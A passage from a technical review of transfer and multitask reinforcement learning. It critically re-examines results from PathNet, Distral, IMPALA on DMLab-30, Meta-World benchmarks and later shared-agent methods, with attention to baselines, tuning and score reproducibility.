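| Gopher | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Hero | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| James Bond | 1.93 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| Krull | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Road Runner | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Robotank | 1.07 | 1.22 | 6.86 |
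| Star Gunner | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Wizard of Wor | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Transfer was positive for 24 pairs, absent for one and negative for 11. Transfer to three games (Road Runner, Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor) was negative whichever game came first. Fine-tuning produced positive transfer for 19 pairs, none for one and negative transfer for 16.

PathNet averaged 1.33 and fine-tuning averaged 1.16, but without a single pair of games, River Raid followed by Robotank, the averages fall to 1.17 and 1.05. Each figure also comes from the best run in a search over settings, and the best of PathNet's 243 attempts will tend to beat the best of the controls' 45 even when the methods are equally good.

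Another problem is that the Atari baseline is a network with a fixed path, whereas measuring transfer requires comparing the same learner with and without earlier tasks. PathNet's advantage could therefore come partly from the search itself. Fernando and colleagues also ran PathNet from scratch on three Labyrinth games, and on two of them it beat the fixed path without any earlier task, with relative scores of 1.10 and 1.25. With an earlier task, PathNet scored 1.05 or 1.15 on the first of these games, depending on the task, and 1.05 or 2.95 on the second. Only the 2.95 is a clear improvement over PathNet from scratch. On the third game, PathNet did worse than the fixed path after either earlier task. The average over all six Labyrinth pairs was 1.26, but it would be 0.93 without the 2.95.

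DeepMind's results for Star Gunner and Robotank are the reverse of Actor-Mimic's. Actor-Mimic pretraining greatly sped up learning on Star Gunner and slowed it on Robotank, while in DeepMind's experiments earlier training cut the Star Gunner score by half or more and helped on Robotank. Parisotto and colleagues had suggested that Robotank lost out because it was the only first-person 3D game in their set, but that is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's nearly sevenfold gain on Robotank after training on River Raid. The studies used different learning algorithms, source games and baselines, any of which could explain the disagreement, so neither alone is a reliable guide to which games benefit from transfer.

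Later work has mostly been less favourable to fine-tuning between Atari games, which both DeepMind studies had found helpful on average. *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021) reports how ten pretrained agents performed on other games under two learning algorithms. With one algorithm, Fishing Derby was the only game that benefited from every source game, while pretraining always hurt performance on Bank Heist and Pong. With the other, there was mostly no transfer. Pretraining on Boxing helped with Fishing Derby, but the reverse hurt. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) describes 111 experiments on three games, where the benefits also varied widely and depended on which game was learned first.

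On five of the six Atari games compared in *Knowledge Flow* (Liu, Peng and Schwing, 2019), fine-tuning a network trained on another game gave a lower final score than training from scratch. On the sixth, Breakout, fine-tuning from Space Invaders scored 261 points, compared with 99 from scratch. Outside Atari, *Reset & Distill* (2024) reports negative transfer when one network learns robot-arm tasks in sequence.

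### Pulling policies toward a shared one

Only the last of the five papers, *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), aimed mainly to improve learning on many tasks at the same time. It opened by saying that sharing a network should save data, but that in practice this is "not usually observed", because updates from different tasks interfere with each other or one task comes to dominate. DeepMind published the paper about seven months before its post on IMPALA.

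Distral gives every task its own policy and adds a shared policy, which it calls the distilled policy. Each task policy learns from reward but pays a penalty for straying from the shared one. With π_i for the policy on task i and π_0 for the shared policy, training maximises

J = Σ_i E{ Σ_t γ^t [ R_i − c_KL log(π_i/π_0) − c_Ent log π_i ] }

R_i is the reward at step t, γ discounts later rewards, and E is the average over the agent's possible runs at the task. The c_KL term is the penalty, which is large when a task policy favours actions to which the shared policy gives a low probability. The c_Ent term rewards randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. Teh and colleagues explain that without this term, the agent might solve an easy task first, and that solution might pull every other policy toward it before the agent has found any reward on the other tasks. The shared policy learns to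 match the average behaviour of the task policies.

Teh and colleagues tested Distral in a grid world of two rooms joined by a corridor, with the goal in a different place for each task. The shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor. This helps wherever the goal is, because an agent that does so reaches the other room sooner than one that wanders at random. Distral learned these tasks much faster than separate agents did.

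The main experiments used three sets of tasks in DeepMind Lab: eight mazes, four navigation tasks and eight levels of laser tag. The baselines were A3C trained separately on each task, one A3C network shared by all tasks, and a version in which each task had its own network plus a shared one. Each method ran four times with each of nine combinations of settings, for a total of 36 runs per set of tasks. The charts count steps per task, so they compare the methods at equal data per task.

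On the mazes, Distral learned faster and finished higher than all three baselines, and it also gave better final results on the navigation tasks. On laser tag, the best baseline was separate training, and Distral was "not significantly better", though it clearly beat the single shared A3C network. Teh and colleagues plotted the individual tasks but reported their conclusions by set. By that count, two sets showed positive transfer on average and one showed none. They rated the variety among tasks as low for the mazes, medium for navigation and high for laser tag, and attributed the laser-tag result to this diversity. The pattern is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared structure, but three sets are too few to confirm it. Teh and colleagues did not test Distral on Atari.

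Distral gives the strongest evidence of the five papers that learning several tasks together can help. But its main results come from multiple networks, one per task and one for the shared policy, so with eight tasks it trains nine. The shared policy can also play every task by itself. Teh and colleagues tested it that way on the mazes and navigation tasks, but not on laser tag.

### Reruns by other groups

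In *Attentive Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bräm, Brunner and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested their own versions of progressive networks and Distral on up to 20 small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a target and in some cases collect or avoid objects on the way. They ran each method ten times for every number of tasks. Progressive networks and Distral both needed fewer steps in total than separate training would have, and with many tasks Distral was the fastest method, slightly ahead of the group's own. These results support the original claims, but the grid worlds were very alike, and the group estimated the steps needed for separate training by multiplying up from single tasks.

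Bräm and colleagues then made the tasks conflict by taking three grid worlds and adding copies with reversed controls, so that the command for left moved the agent right. Distral needed more steps on these tasks than on six picked at random, because one shared policy couldn't suit both sets of controls. Progressive networks performed about as well as before.

DeepMind's follow-up to progressive networks, *Progress & Compress* (2018), avoids their endless growth by learning each new game in a reusable column and then distilling it into a permanent one. It reports positive transfer on Atari, provided that the program resets the reusable column before each game. Two versions of a rival method, which protects the weights that matter most for old games, lost over 40% of their final performance on average. *CORA* (2021) tests independent implementations of Progress & Compress and three other methods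 on a sequence of Atari games, but does not include progressive networks.

There is less evidence on PathNet. Liu and colleagues compared their method with both PathNet and progressive networks on Atari, but they read the older scores off the published charts because neither paper gave exact figures. Their comparison therefore can't be used to judge whether the original results would recur.

Liu and colleagues ran Distral on Atari games, which its inventors had left out. They trained it on Kung-Fu Master, Hero and Seaquest together, with 40 million steps per game. Its policy for Kung-Fu Master scored 27,433, about 7% below the 29,446 of their own A3C agent trained on that game alone. This is weak evidence of negative transfer, because it covers one game and comes from a group with a competing method to promote. The result is more useful for showing how much the baseline matters. The score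 originally published for A3C on Kung-Fu Master was 3,046, roughly a tenth of what Liu and colleagues got from it, so the same Distral run would have looked like a ninefold gain over the published figure.

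## The IMPALA claim and the re-runs of its baseline

Unlike Distral, which used a separate network for each task, IMPALA used a single network for all 30 tasks of DMLab-30, and Espeholt and colleagues reported that it outscored 30 separate experts. They also published the score on every task, so readers can check which tasks the advantage came from. Over the next two years, other DeepMind researchers changed the comparison by giving the agent better controls, training the experts thirty times longer and building stronger shared agents.

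### Actors, a learner and a correction

IMPALA divides the work between programs called actors, which play the tasks, and a learner, which trains the network. Before each stretch of play, an actor copies the learner's latest weights. It then plays for 100 steps and sends the learner a record of its observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability of each action under its policy. The learner combines records from many actors into a batch and updates the weights on a graphics processor. For multitask training, Espeholt and colleagues assigned a fixed number of actors to each task. The network received no label for the task.

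The actors don't wait for the learner, so the learner may have updated the weights several times before a record arrives. The record then reflects a slightly outdated policy. IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace, which gives each step a weight:

ρ_t = min[1, π(a_t | x_t) / μ(a_t | x_t)]

Here x_t is the state, a_t the action, μ the actor's old policy and π the learner's current one. Suppose an actor fired its laser when μ gave that action a probability of 0.4, and π now gives it 0.1. The step gets a weight of 0.25, because the current policy is a quarter as likely to take that action. If π gave it 0.8 instead, the ratio would be 2, and the formula would cap the weight at 1.

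The network also estimates V(x), the reward it expects from state x onward. V-trace moves that estimate toward the target

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ_t γ^(t−s) (ρ_s … ρ_{t−1}) ρ_t [r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)]

The term in square brackets measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the network predicted, and γ discounts later steps. The product of weights reduces the influence of later steps when the two policies have diverged. If the policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary multi-step target.

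On one navigation task, agents averaged 229.2 points with the V-trace correction and 94.9 without any correction. V-trace has nothing to do with transfer, but it made training on 30 tasks practical by letting IMPALA learn from many actors at once. With one learner, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach a level on DMLab-30 that the older A3C algorithm approached after seven and a half days.

### Thirty experts against one network

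The table gives the mean capped scores of the main agents on DMLab-30. All but one used the same deep network, which had 15 convolutional layers and about 1.6 million weights.

| Agent | Mean capped score |
|---|---|
| A3C, shared | 23.8% |
| IMPALA, shared, smaller network | 37.1% |
| IMPALA, 30 single-task experts | 44.5% |
| IMPALA, shared | 46.5% |
| IMPALA, shared, with PBT | 49.4% |
| IMPALA, shared, with PBT and eight learners | 49.1% |

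Much of this comparison was fair. The experts ran the same algorithm as the shared agent, with the same reward adjustment, and Espeholt and colleagues drew the settings for both from the same ranges. Each expert trained on about 333 million frames, as many as the shared agent had on each task. Together, the 30 experts had about 30 times as many weights as the shared agent, so a larger network does not explain the shared agent's win.

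The tuning was less even, because the shared agent got population-based training (PBT) and the experts did not. The shared agent led by 4.9 points with PBT and 2.0 points without it, so about three-fifths of the headline lead appeared only with PBT. PBT also selected agents by their mean capped score, the same measure used in the table.

The experts faced another restriction. Espeholt and colleagues chose one group of settings, such as the learning rate, for all 30 experts. If S_i(h) is the score on task i with settings h, they looked for the settings that gave the best average, although tuning each expert separately could only have raised it:

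(1/30) Σ_i max_h S_i(h) ≥ max_h (1/30) Σ_i S_i(h)

The restriction removed one of the practical advantages of training experts, which is that each network can be tuned for its own task. One could defend it because the shared agent also had to use the same settings for every task. The paper gives no scores for separately tuned experts, so the size of the advantage is unknown, but a gain of only 2 points would have erased the lead that the shared agent had without PBT.

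The effect of chance is also hard to judge, because the table lists only the best agent of each type, without the spread across seeds. The two versions with PBT differed by only 0.3 points, which suggests that scores were fairly stable, but two runs are too few to be sure.

### Gains in language and navigation, losses in foraging

The shared agent with PBT scored higher than the experts on 19 tasks, lower on eight and the same on three. Normalising two rows of the paper's table shows how far apart the results could be. In one language task, where the agent has to select an object from a written instruction, random play scores 1.9 points and the human reference 280.7. The expert scored 189.0 and the shared agent 301.7:

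expert: (189.0 − 1.9) / (280.7 − 1.9) = 67%

shared agent: (301.7 − 1.9) / (280.7 − 1.9) = 108%, which the cap reduces to 100%

The largest loss was on a task set on a large, fixed map of natural-looking terrain. Random play scores 2.2 points there and the human reference 36.9, while the expert scored 34.7 and the shared agent 12.2:

expert: (34.7 − 2.2) / (36.9 − 2.2) = 94%

shared agent: (12.2 − 2.2) / (36.9 − 2.2) = 29%

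The same calculation for all 30 tasks, averaged by type, gives the following results.

| Type of task | Tasks | Experts | Shared agent with PBT | Difference, in points | Higher / lower / equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 58.4% | 82.0% | +23.6 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| Exploring mazes | 8 | 56.1% | 72.4% | +16.3 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Paths with no way back | 2 | 24.7% | 37.9% | +13.2 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
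| Laser tag | 4 | 15.3% | 19.2% | +3.9 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Psychology tests | 4 | 19.6% | 18.7% | −0.9 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Objects and puzzles in rooms | 5 | 40.7% | 39.0% | −1.7 | 2 / 3 / 0 |
| Natural terrain | 3 | 86.1% | 50.3% | −35.8 | 0 / 3 / 0 |

The gains make sense in that they include groups of tasks requiring the same skill. The shared agent did better on all eight exploration tasks, which require it to find its way around a maze. Much of its lead comes from the language tasks, which require it to connect written words with what it sees. On the other 26 tasks, the lead falls to 2.0 points.

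The natural-terrain tasks show equally consistent negative transfer. The largest loss may come from the fact that an expert can devote its whole network to one fixed map, while a shared agent has to use the same weights for 29 other tasks. But the shared agent also lost 20 to 22 points on the two tasks where the terrain varies, so memorising the map can't be the whole explanation. Across all 30 tasks, the losses total 181 points and the gains 329, so the losses cancel more than half of the gains.

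The laser tag results differ by task in a way the average doesn't show. On three of the four tasks, the experts learned almost nothing and scored about the same as random play, while the shared agent reached between 4% and 23%. On the fourth, the expert reached 61% and the shared agent only 36%. Practice on this easier task may have helped the shared agent begin scoring on the harder ones, but learning all four together may also have made it worse at the easier one.

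Capping the scores reduced the shared agent's lead from 7.7 points to 4.9, because the shared agent scored well above the human reference on three language tasks. The formula has no lower limit, though, and the expert on one language task scored −17%. Counting that score as zero would reduce the lead by about half a point.

### Atari pointed the other way

Espeholt and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game for both the shared agent and the experts. The shared agent's median score was 59.7% of the human reference, compared with 191.8% for experts with the deep network. This time the tuning clearly favoured the shared agent, which used population-based training with 24 copies, while the experts all used one fixed set of hyperparameters.

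The scores for individual games are as one-sided as the medians. The shared agent scored lower than the deep experts on 48 games, higher on eight, and the same on Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored zero. Two of the eight gains, on Pitfall and Venture, were a point or less.

Some of the other gains are larger and resemble those on laser tag. The experts scored zero on both Enduro and Freeway, while the shared agent scored 971 and 21.4. Training on other games may have helped the shared agent get started, but PBT could also explain the gains, since it adjusted how much the agent explored. Training an expert with PBT on each of these two games would have distinguished between these explanations.

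The paper describes the Atari result as competitive with a standard baseline, an A3C expert with a smaller network. That is a reasonable way to present a first attempt at all 57 games, but it is not evidence of positive transfer. Comparing the deep shared agent with the deep experts comes closest to isolating transfer, and it shows strongly negative transfer on most games.

### Controls that made some tasks impossible

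The first important correction came from Hessel and colleagues, a group that included two of IMPALA's inventors, Espeholt and Soyer. They found that the original agent could not solve some DMLab-30 tasks because it lacked the necessary controls. It had nine actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right at one speed, moving forward while turning either way, and firing. It could not look up or down, which a few of the psychology tests require, or make the small turns that help with aiming in laser tag.

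They replaced the single turning speed with a slow one and a fast one, and added looking up and down, for a total of 15 actions. With these controls, a shared IMPALA agent with PBT scored 58.4%, 9.0 points above the original. The new controls therefore raised the score by nearly twice the lead that Espeholt and colleagues attributed to transfer.

Hessel and colleagues also retrained the agent with the old actions and ran each version three times. The ranges of scores for the old and new actions did not overlap, so the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance. PopArt, their method for evening out differences in reward size, then raised the score to 72.8%.

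The agents' limited controls may also have distorted the original comparison. On two of the psychology tests, both the expert and the shared agent scored 0.0, probably because neither could look where it needed to. These count as ties, but the agents never had a chance to differ. On laser tag, coarse aiming may have made hits so rare that three of the experts never started learning. With finer aim, they might have learned without help from other tasks, in which case some of the apparent transfer would disappear.

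Hessel and colleagues did not train experts with the new actions. Only the shared agent had the better controls and PopArt, so the 28-point difference between its 72.8% and the original experts' 44.5% does not measure the benefit of sharing.

### Experts with thirty times the data

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, applied the same correction to the experts. The paper is mainly about R2D2, an agent that trains a separate network for each task and learns from a large store of its own past play. But Kapturowski and colleagues also retrained deep IMPALA experts as a baseline, with the richer set of actions and 10 billion frames per expert instead of about 333 million. The mean capped score was 85.1%, nearly double the original 44.5%.

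The new experts scored 12.3 points above the shared PopArt agent and 26.7 points above the shared IMPALA agent with the same actions. These gaps alone don't show that separate training was much better, because this is the severe comparison, in which every network trains on the same number of frames. The experts therefore used 300 billion frames in all, while each shared agent used 10 billion.

The 85.1% comes from one seed, but this matters less here than it would for a shared agent, where one unlucky run can lower the scores on all 30 tasks together. The 30 experts train independently, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out in the average. If chance typically moved each expert's score by 10 points (an invented figure), it would move the average by only 10/√30, or about 1.8 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points.

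A harder problem is that the rise of 40.6 points came from both a richer action set and longer training, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate them, we would need the score of the richer-action experts after 333 million frames. The original finding of positive transfer at equal data per task would survive the correction if that score was below 58.4%, and would reverse if it was above.

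The new experts undermine one statement in the original paper. Espeholt and colleagues wrote in a caption that multitask training "converges at higher accuracy" than expert training. If the original experts had converged, meaning that further training would bring little improvement, nearly all of the rise to 85.1% would have to come from the new actions. That is hard to believe, since the same change of actions raised the shared agent's score by only 9 points. More likely, many of the experts were still improving when their training stopped.

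### Stronger shared agents

Within a year, a shared agent had caught up with experts that used thirty times as much data in total. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new learning algorithm and used it to train one network on DMLab-30 for 10 billion frames across all tasks. Its score matched that of R2D2+, a larger version of R2D2 designed for DMLab, which was trained separately on each task for 10 billion frames.

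V-MPO keeps the half of the actions in each batch of play that turned out best compared with the network's predictions. It moves the policy toward these actions, giving the most weight to the best of them, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Song and colleagues kept the settings fixed throughout each run instead of using PBT, so V-MPO's result can't be due to the tuning advantage that the original IMPALA agent had.

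However, V-MPO and R2D2+ are also different algorithms. On the individual DMLab tasks that Song and colleagues chose as examples, V-MPO experts, trained without sharing, scored substantially higher than both R2D2+ and IMPALA. Part of the shared agent's success must therefore come from a better algorithm, and measuring how much came from sharing would require a full set of 30 V-MPO experts.

Even that comparison would still need adjusting for network size. Song and colleagues' multitask network had four times as many channels as the single-task network in each section of its image-processing part, and three layers of memory units instead of two. Giving more capacity to a network that has more to learn is reasonable, but the original IMPALA comparison used the same network architecture for the experts and the shared agent.

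They also trained the shared agent with pixel control, an additional task in which the network learns to cause changes in the image. This gives it something to learn from even when rewards are rare. Hessel and colleagues had already shown that their shared agent with PopArt, pixel control and the richer actions could match the original IMPALA agent's score with one-thirtieth of the frames. Both agents were shared, so sharing can't explain that difference. A thirtyfold difference in data between V-MPO and R2D2+ is therefore not, by itself, a sign of transfer.

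*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) introduces LASER, an agent that adds a memory of past play to IMPALA and learns from seven old samples for every new one. It also uses PopArt and pixel control. After 10 billion steps across all the tasks, the shared agent scored 79.6% on DMLab-30. It scored 5.5 points below the retrained experts but used a thirtieth of their frames.

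Another version of LASER scored 81.7%. For this version, Schmitt and colleagues trained ten agents with different settings at once and had them all learn from a shared memory. At first, these agents did worse than agents with no memory, because V-trace gives biased estimates when the old and current policies differ greatly. The researchers solved this by having each agent ignore experience from policies too unlike its own.

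The 81.7% is weaker evidence about data, because the winning agent could learn from what nine others had collected. Even for the 79.6%, Schmitt and colleagues picked the best result from a sweep of ten agents. If one counts the frames of all ten, LASER used 100 billion, which is a third of the retrained experts' 300 billion. (That 300 billion leaves out any runs used to tune the experts, so the true fraction could be lower than a third.)

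Schmitt and colleagues did not train single-task experts on DMLab-30, so LASER does not directly measure transfer either. On Atari they trained a separate network for each game. They said they chose DMLab-30 for multitask training because its images and dynamics are more consistent across tasks, which fits the pattern of the original IMPALA results.

The table collects the DMLab-30 results. Frame counts cover one agent or one set of experts and exclude the other copies in a sweep or population. V-MPO is missing because Song and colleagues presented its result as a curve. The last three shared scores are probably slightly too high, since Schmitt and colleagues list PopArt at 73.5%, its score on the training versions of the tasks, rather than the 72.8% that includes the test versions.

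| Agent | Networks | Frames per task | Frames in all | Mean capped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA experts, original actions | 30 | 333 million | 10 billion | 44.5% |
| IMPALA with PBT, original actions | 1 | 333 million | 10 billion | 49.4% |
| IMPALA with PBT, richer actions | 1 | 333 million | 10 billion | 58.4% |
| PopArt | 1 | 333 million | 10 billion | 72.8% |
| PopArt with pixel control | 1 | 333 million | 10 billion | 77.6% |
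| LASER | 1 | 333 million | 10 billion | 79.6% |
| LASER, memory common to ten agents | 1 | 333 million | 10 billion | 81.7% |
| IMPALA experts, richer actions | 30 | 10 billion | 300 billion | 85.1% |

### Higher final scores or less data

DeepMind's announcement had not specified whether "positive transfer" meant higher final scores or less data, and the later results affect the two claims differently.

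The claim of higher final scores rests almost entirely on the original comparison, in which the shared agent did have a higher average at 333 million frames per task under the original controls. But the lead was 2.0 points with similar tuning, the agents could not solve some of the tasks, and the experts could go on to score far higher. In V-MPO, the best later evidence for sharing, a shared agent equalled strong experts but did not beat them.

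The later results don't prove that experts have the higher ceiling, either. A shared agent would need 300 billion frames to get 10 billion on each task, and none of the shared agents in the table came close. PopArt and LASER might have kept improving too. The claim that sharing leads to a higher final score on DMLab-30 is therefore unproven, and DeepMind's original evidence was too weak to support it.

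The claim about data has held up better. In the original experiment, the shared agent outperformed the experts throughout training when both used the same algorithm, network and amount of data per task. V-MPO and LASER later showed that one network could do well on DMLab-30 with far less data than the best experts had used. Someone who wants an agent for all 30 tasks can therefore save data by training a shared one, whatever the reason for the saving.

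The thirtyfold saving may not all come from transfer. It compares the number of frames each agent had used when training ended, and experts may come close to their final scores long before 10 billion frames. If R2D2+ had reached nearly the same average after 2 billion frames per task, the saving would be sixfold. Measuring the saving properly would require knowing how many frames each agent needs to reach a given score.

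Transfer is the gain of a shared agent over experts of the same kind at equal data per task, here 333 million frames. If the shared V-MPO agent gained nothing from transfer, V-MPO experts would have to match R2D2+ with a thirtieth of its data on each task. That seems unlikely, even though V-MPO did so well on single tasks, so sharing probably saved some data on average. The losses on natural terrain suggest that it did not save data on every task.

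## Later comparisons of shared and separate training

The DMLab-30 results are hard to interpret because the retrained experts had both better controls and more data than the original ones. A cleaner comparison trains one algorithm on the same tasks together and separately, with equal data per task and several seeds. Researchers have since run such comparisons, mainly on simulated robots. Their results suggest that sharing can greatly reduce the data needed when tasks are similar, but the reduction depends heavily on network design. In one comparison, the separately trained experts eventually caught up.

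### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed *Meta-World* as a benchmark on which positive transfer should be possible. They considered Atari games too different from one another for that, so all 50 of their tasks use the same simulated robot arm at the same table. The tasks include opening a door, closing a drawer, pressing a button, hammering in a screw and inserting a peg, and most combine reaching, pushing and grasping. Closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost identical, depending on where the objects are, so practice at one should help with the other.

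The agent receives 39 numbers rather than images, including the positions of the robot's hand, up to two objects and the goal. It responds with four numbers, three to move the hand and one to set the force of the gripper. The reward functions give credit for partial progress, such as moving the hand toward an object, so the agent gets useful feedback before it completes a task. The agent succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal, typically within a few centimetres.

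Two settings test multitask learning. MT10 has ten of the tasks and MT50 has all 50. In both, a label tells the agent which task it faces, and the score is its average success rate on the tasks it trained on. (Other settings hold out tasks to test meta-learning.)

In a revised version of the paper, Yu and colleagues tested four shared agents with ten seeds each. The best was soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. It reached a 68.3% success rate on MT10 but 38.5% on MT50. PPO reached 30.5% on MT10 and 35.4% on MT50. These figures average the maximum success rates the agents reached, which may be higher than the rates at the end of training.

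Yu and colleagues also trained separate agents on each task, with three seeds. SAC learned all 50 tasks "to some degree", and PPO learned a large majority. They concluded that existing algorithms could learn the tasks individually reasonably well but struggled to learn even ten at once.

Yu and colleagues did not design this experiment to measure negative transfer, although the result resembles it. They trained the separate agents only to check that each task was solvable "provided enough data". The shared agent may have done badly because its network was too small, even if the tasks did not otherwise interfere with each other. A single-task SAC policy had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the shared policy had two of 400, which gave it about two and a half times as many weights for ten or 50 times as many tasks.

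### Ten agents against one

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023) provides a more direct comparison. It introduces MOORE, a shared network that combines several modules and forces them to compute different features. It also lists scores for plain SAC on MT10, trained either separately on each task or on all ten together. The table below gives average success rates over ten runs, with varying goal positions. A step is one action by the agent, and the step counts are totals across all ten tasks, so 20 million steps means 2 million per task.

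| Total steps | Ten separate SAC agents | One shared SAC agent | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0% | 34.9% | +24.9 |
| 2 million | 17.7% | 49.3% | +31.6 |
| 3 million | 18.7% | 57.1% | +38.4 |
| 5 million | 20.0% | 60.2% | +40.2 |
| 10 million | 48.0% | 61.6% | +13.6 |
| 15 million | 57.7% | 65.6% | +7.9 |
| 20 million | 61.9% | 62.9% | +1.0 |

At equal data per task, sharing made learning much faster but hardly changed the final score. The shared agent reached 57% after 3 million steps, while the separate agents needed 15 million. The shared agent led by 40 points at 5 million steps, but by 20 million it had stopped improving and led by only one point, so the measured benefit of sharing depended on when training stopped. The final gap could easily be chance, since the shared agent's scores had a standard deviation of 8.0 points across runs.

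The same figures also allow the stricter comparison, at equal total data. After 2 million steps each, the separate agents averaged 61.9% and the shared agent 49.3%, which is 12.6 points lower. Training on the other nine tasks helped, but less than the same amount of training on the task itself.

The separate agents were still improving at the end, so more data might have put them ahead at equal data per task too.

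MOORE itself reached 88.7%, 26.8 points above the separate SAC agents. Because MOORE also has a different network, that gap doesn't measure transfer. Hendawy and colleagues would have needed to train MOORE separately on each task to find out how much of the gain came from sharing. Their comparison in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava, has the same problem. MOORE clearly outscored separate PPO agents there over 30 runs, but those agents didn't have MOORE's network either. The researchers noted the result because earlier work had usually treated single-task scores as an upper limit.

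### One method, several scores

Hendawy and colleagues took the SAC scores from an earlier paper instead of running SAC themselves. According to them, the baselines in that paper also benefited from restarts, because the experimenters stopped and relaunched any run whose training error exploded. Restarts can inflate the scores of a method whose runs often fail.

Copying scores is especially risky on Meta-World, where published results for the same method differ widely. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran shared SAC with three seeds as a baseline for its own method and reported far lower scores than the two earlier papers.

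| Source of the score for shared SAC | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Quillen and colleagues, maximum success rates | 68.3% | 38.5% |
| Hendawy and colleagues, varying goals | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| Yu, Yang and colleagues, fixed goals | 47% | 26% |
| Yu, Yang and colleagues, varying goals | 36% | 25% |

Subtracting the separate agents' 61.9% on MT10 from each of these scores gives an apparent transfer of anywhere from +6.4 to −25.9 points, depending on which paper the shared agent's score comes from. Differences in scoring and training length explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it. Yu, Yang and colleagues trained for 15 million steps on MT10, and after the same number of steps the shared agent in Hendawy and colleagues' table had reached 65.6%.

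Another cause was an undocumented change to Meta-World's reward functions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), a team that included three of the benchmark's creators, reported it in *Meta-World+*. In the pick-and-place task, the original function (V1) gave a reward of around 1,200 per step on success, while its replacement (V2) gives at most 10. Researchers had been comparing scores from different versions as if they came from the same benchmark.

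McLean and colleagues reimplemented several shared methods and tested them with both sets of rewards, using ten seeds. They summarised the runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Their MT10 results for three methods show how flawed the comparison had been.

| Method | Published score | Rerun with V1 rewards | Rerun with V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
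| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but MOORE used the V2 rewards and Soft Modularization used V1. When both used V2, Soft Modularization scored slightly higher. PaCo's published score is higher than either rerun partly because its inventors used two extra techniques to stabilise training, which McLean and colleagues left out.

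Every multitask method they tested did better with the V2 rewards. They attribute this to the more even reward sizes, much as Hessel and colleagues had found with PopArt. A single-task agent never has to balance a task that yields a reward of 1,200 against one that yields far less, so the V1 rewards probably put shared agents at a particular disadvantage. Some of the negative transfer on the early benchmark may therefore have come from its reward functions.

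Even standardised reruns of the same method can produce different scores. *Meta-World+* reports 65.3% for MOORE on MT50 with V2 rewards, while *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), from the same year and with the same two lead authors, reports 72.0%. A difference of a few points between a shared agent in one paper and separate agents in another is therefore poor evidence of positive or negative transfer. *Meta-World+* recommends that researchers run their own baselines instead of copying scores.

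### Recent agents with single-task baselines

Some of the best evidence for positive transfer comes from *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025), which compares the same algorithm, BRC, trained on single tasks and on whole sets of tasks. The sets included the 50 Meta-World tasks, several groups of walking and handling tasks for simulated dogs and humanoids, 85 objects for a robotic hand to manipulate, and 26 Atari games. For most of the sets, BRC builds on SAC, adding a much larger network for predicting future reward and a learned code for each task. Every method was run with at least five seeds, and the shared agent got a fixed number of steps per task, such as 500,000 on Meta-World.

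Shared BRC agents did as well as or better than separate BRC agents across these sets. On 20 humanoid tasks, the shared agent needed about half as much data per task as the best single-task methods and made a fortieth as many updates to its weights. Unlike in the IMPALA experiment, tuning can't easily explain the shared agent's lead, because Nauman and colleagues used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for single tasks.

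They also trained shared agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and scored each agent on the three tasks common to all of them: walking, climbing stairs and crossing a sloping surface. Scores on those three rose as other tasks were added, most clearly in the largest networks. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a single comparison with experts, because the algorithm and the amount of training on the three tasks stayed the same.

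However, ordinary SAC still did worse with sharing. When Nauman and colleagues gave it a shared network with a separate output layer for each task, its average over 171 tasks was lower than that of separate SAC agents. On nine humanoid tasks, even BRC with separate output layers beat the experts only when the network was large enough. The same tasks can therefore show positive or negative transfer depending on how the network is built, so a poor result for one shared agent doesn't prove that training on those tasks together can't help.

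This seems to conflict with the table from Hendawy and colleagues, where plain shared SAC learned much faster than separate agents. The disagreement could arise because the 171 tasks use several kinds of robot, or because some of them, such as the walking humanoids and the many-jointed hand, are harder to control than Meta-World's arm.

On Atari, the evidence for a benefit is weaker. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on 26 games, with 100,000 steps per game. The agent learns a model that predicts what will happen in each game and then practises inside that model. Its mean human-normalised score was 110.4%, against 114.2% for 26 separate agents trained with STORM, an earlier method of the same type. Zhang and colleagues ran STORM themselves, using its official code and settings. Their shared agent took up half as much storage as the 26 separate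 ones.

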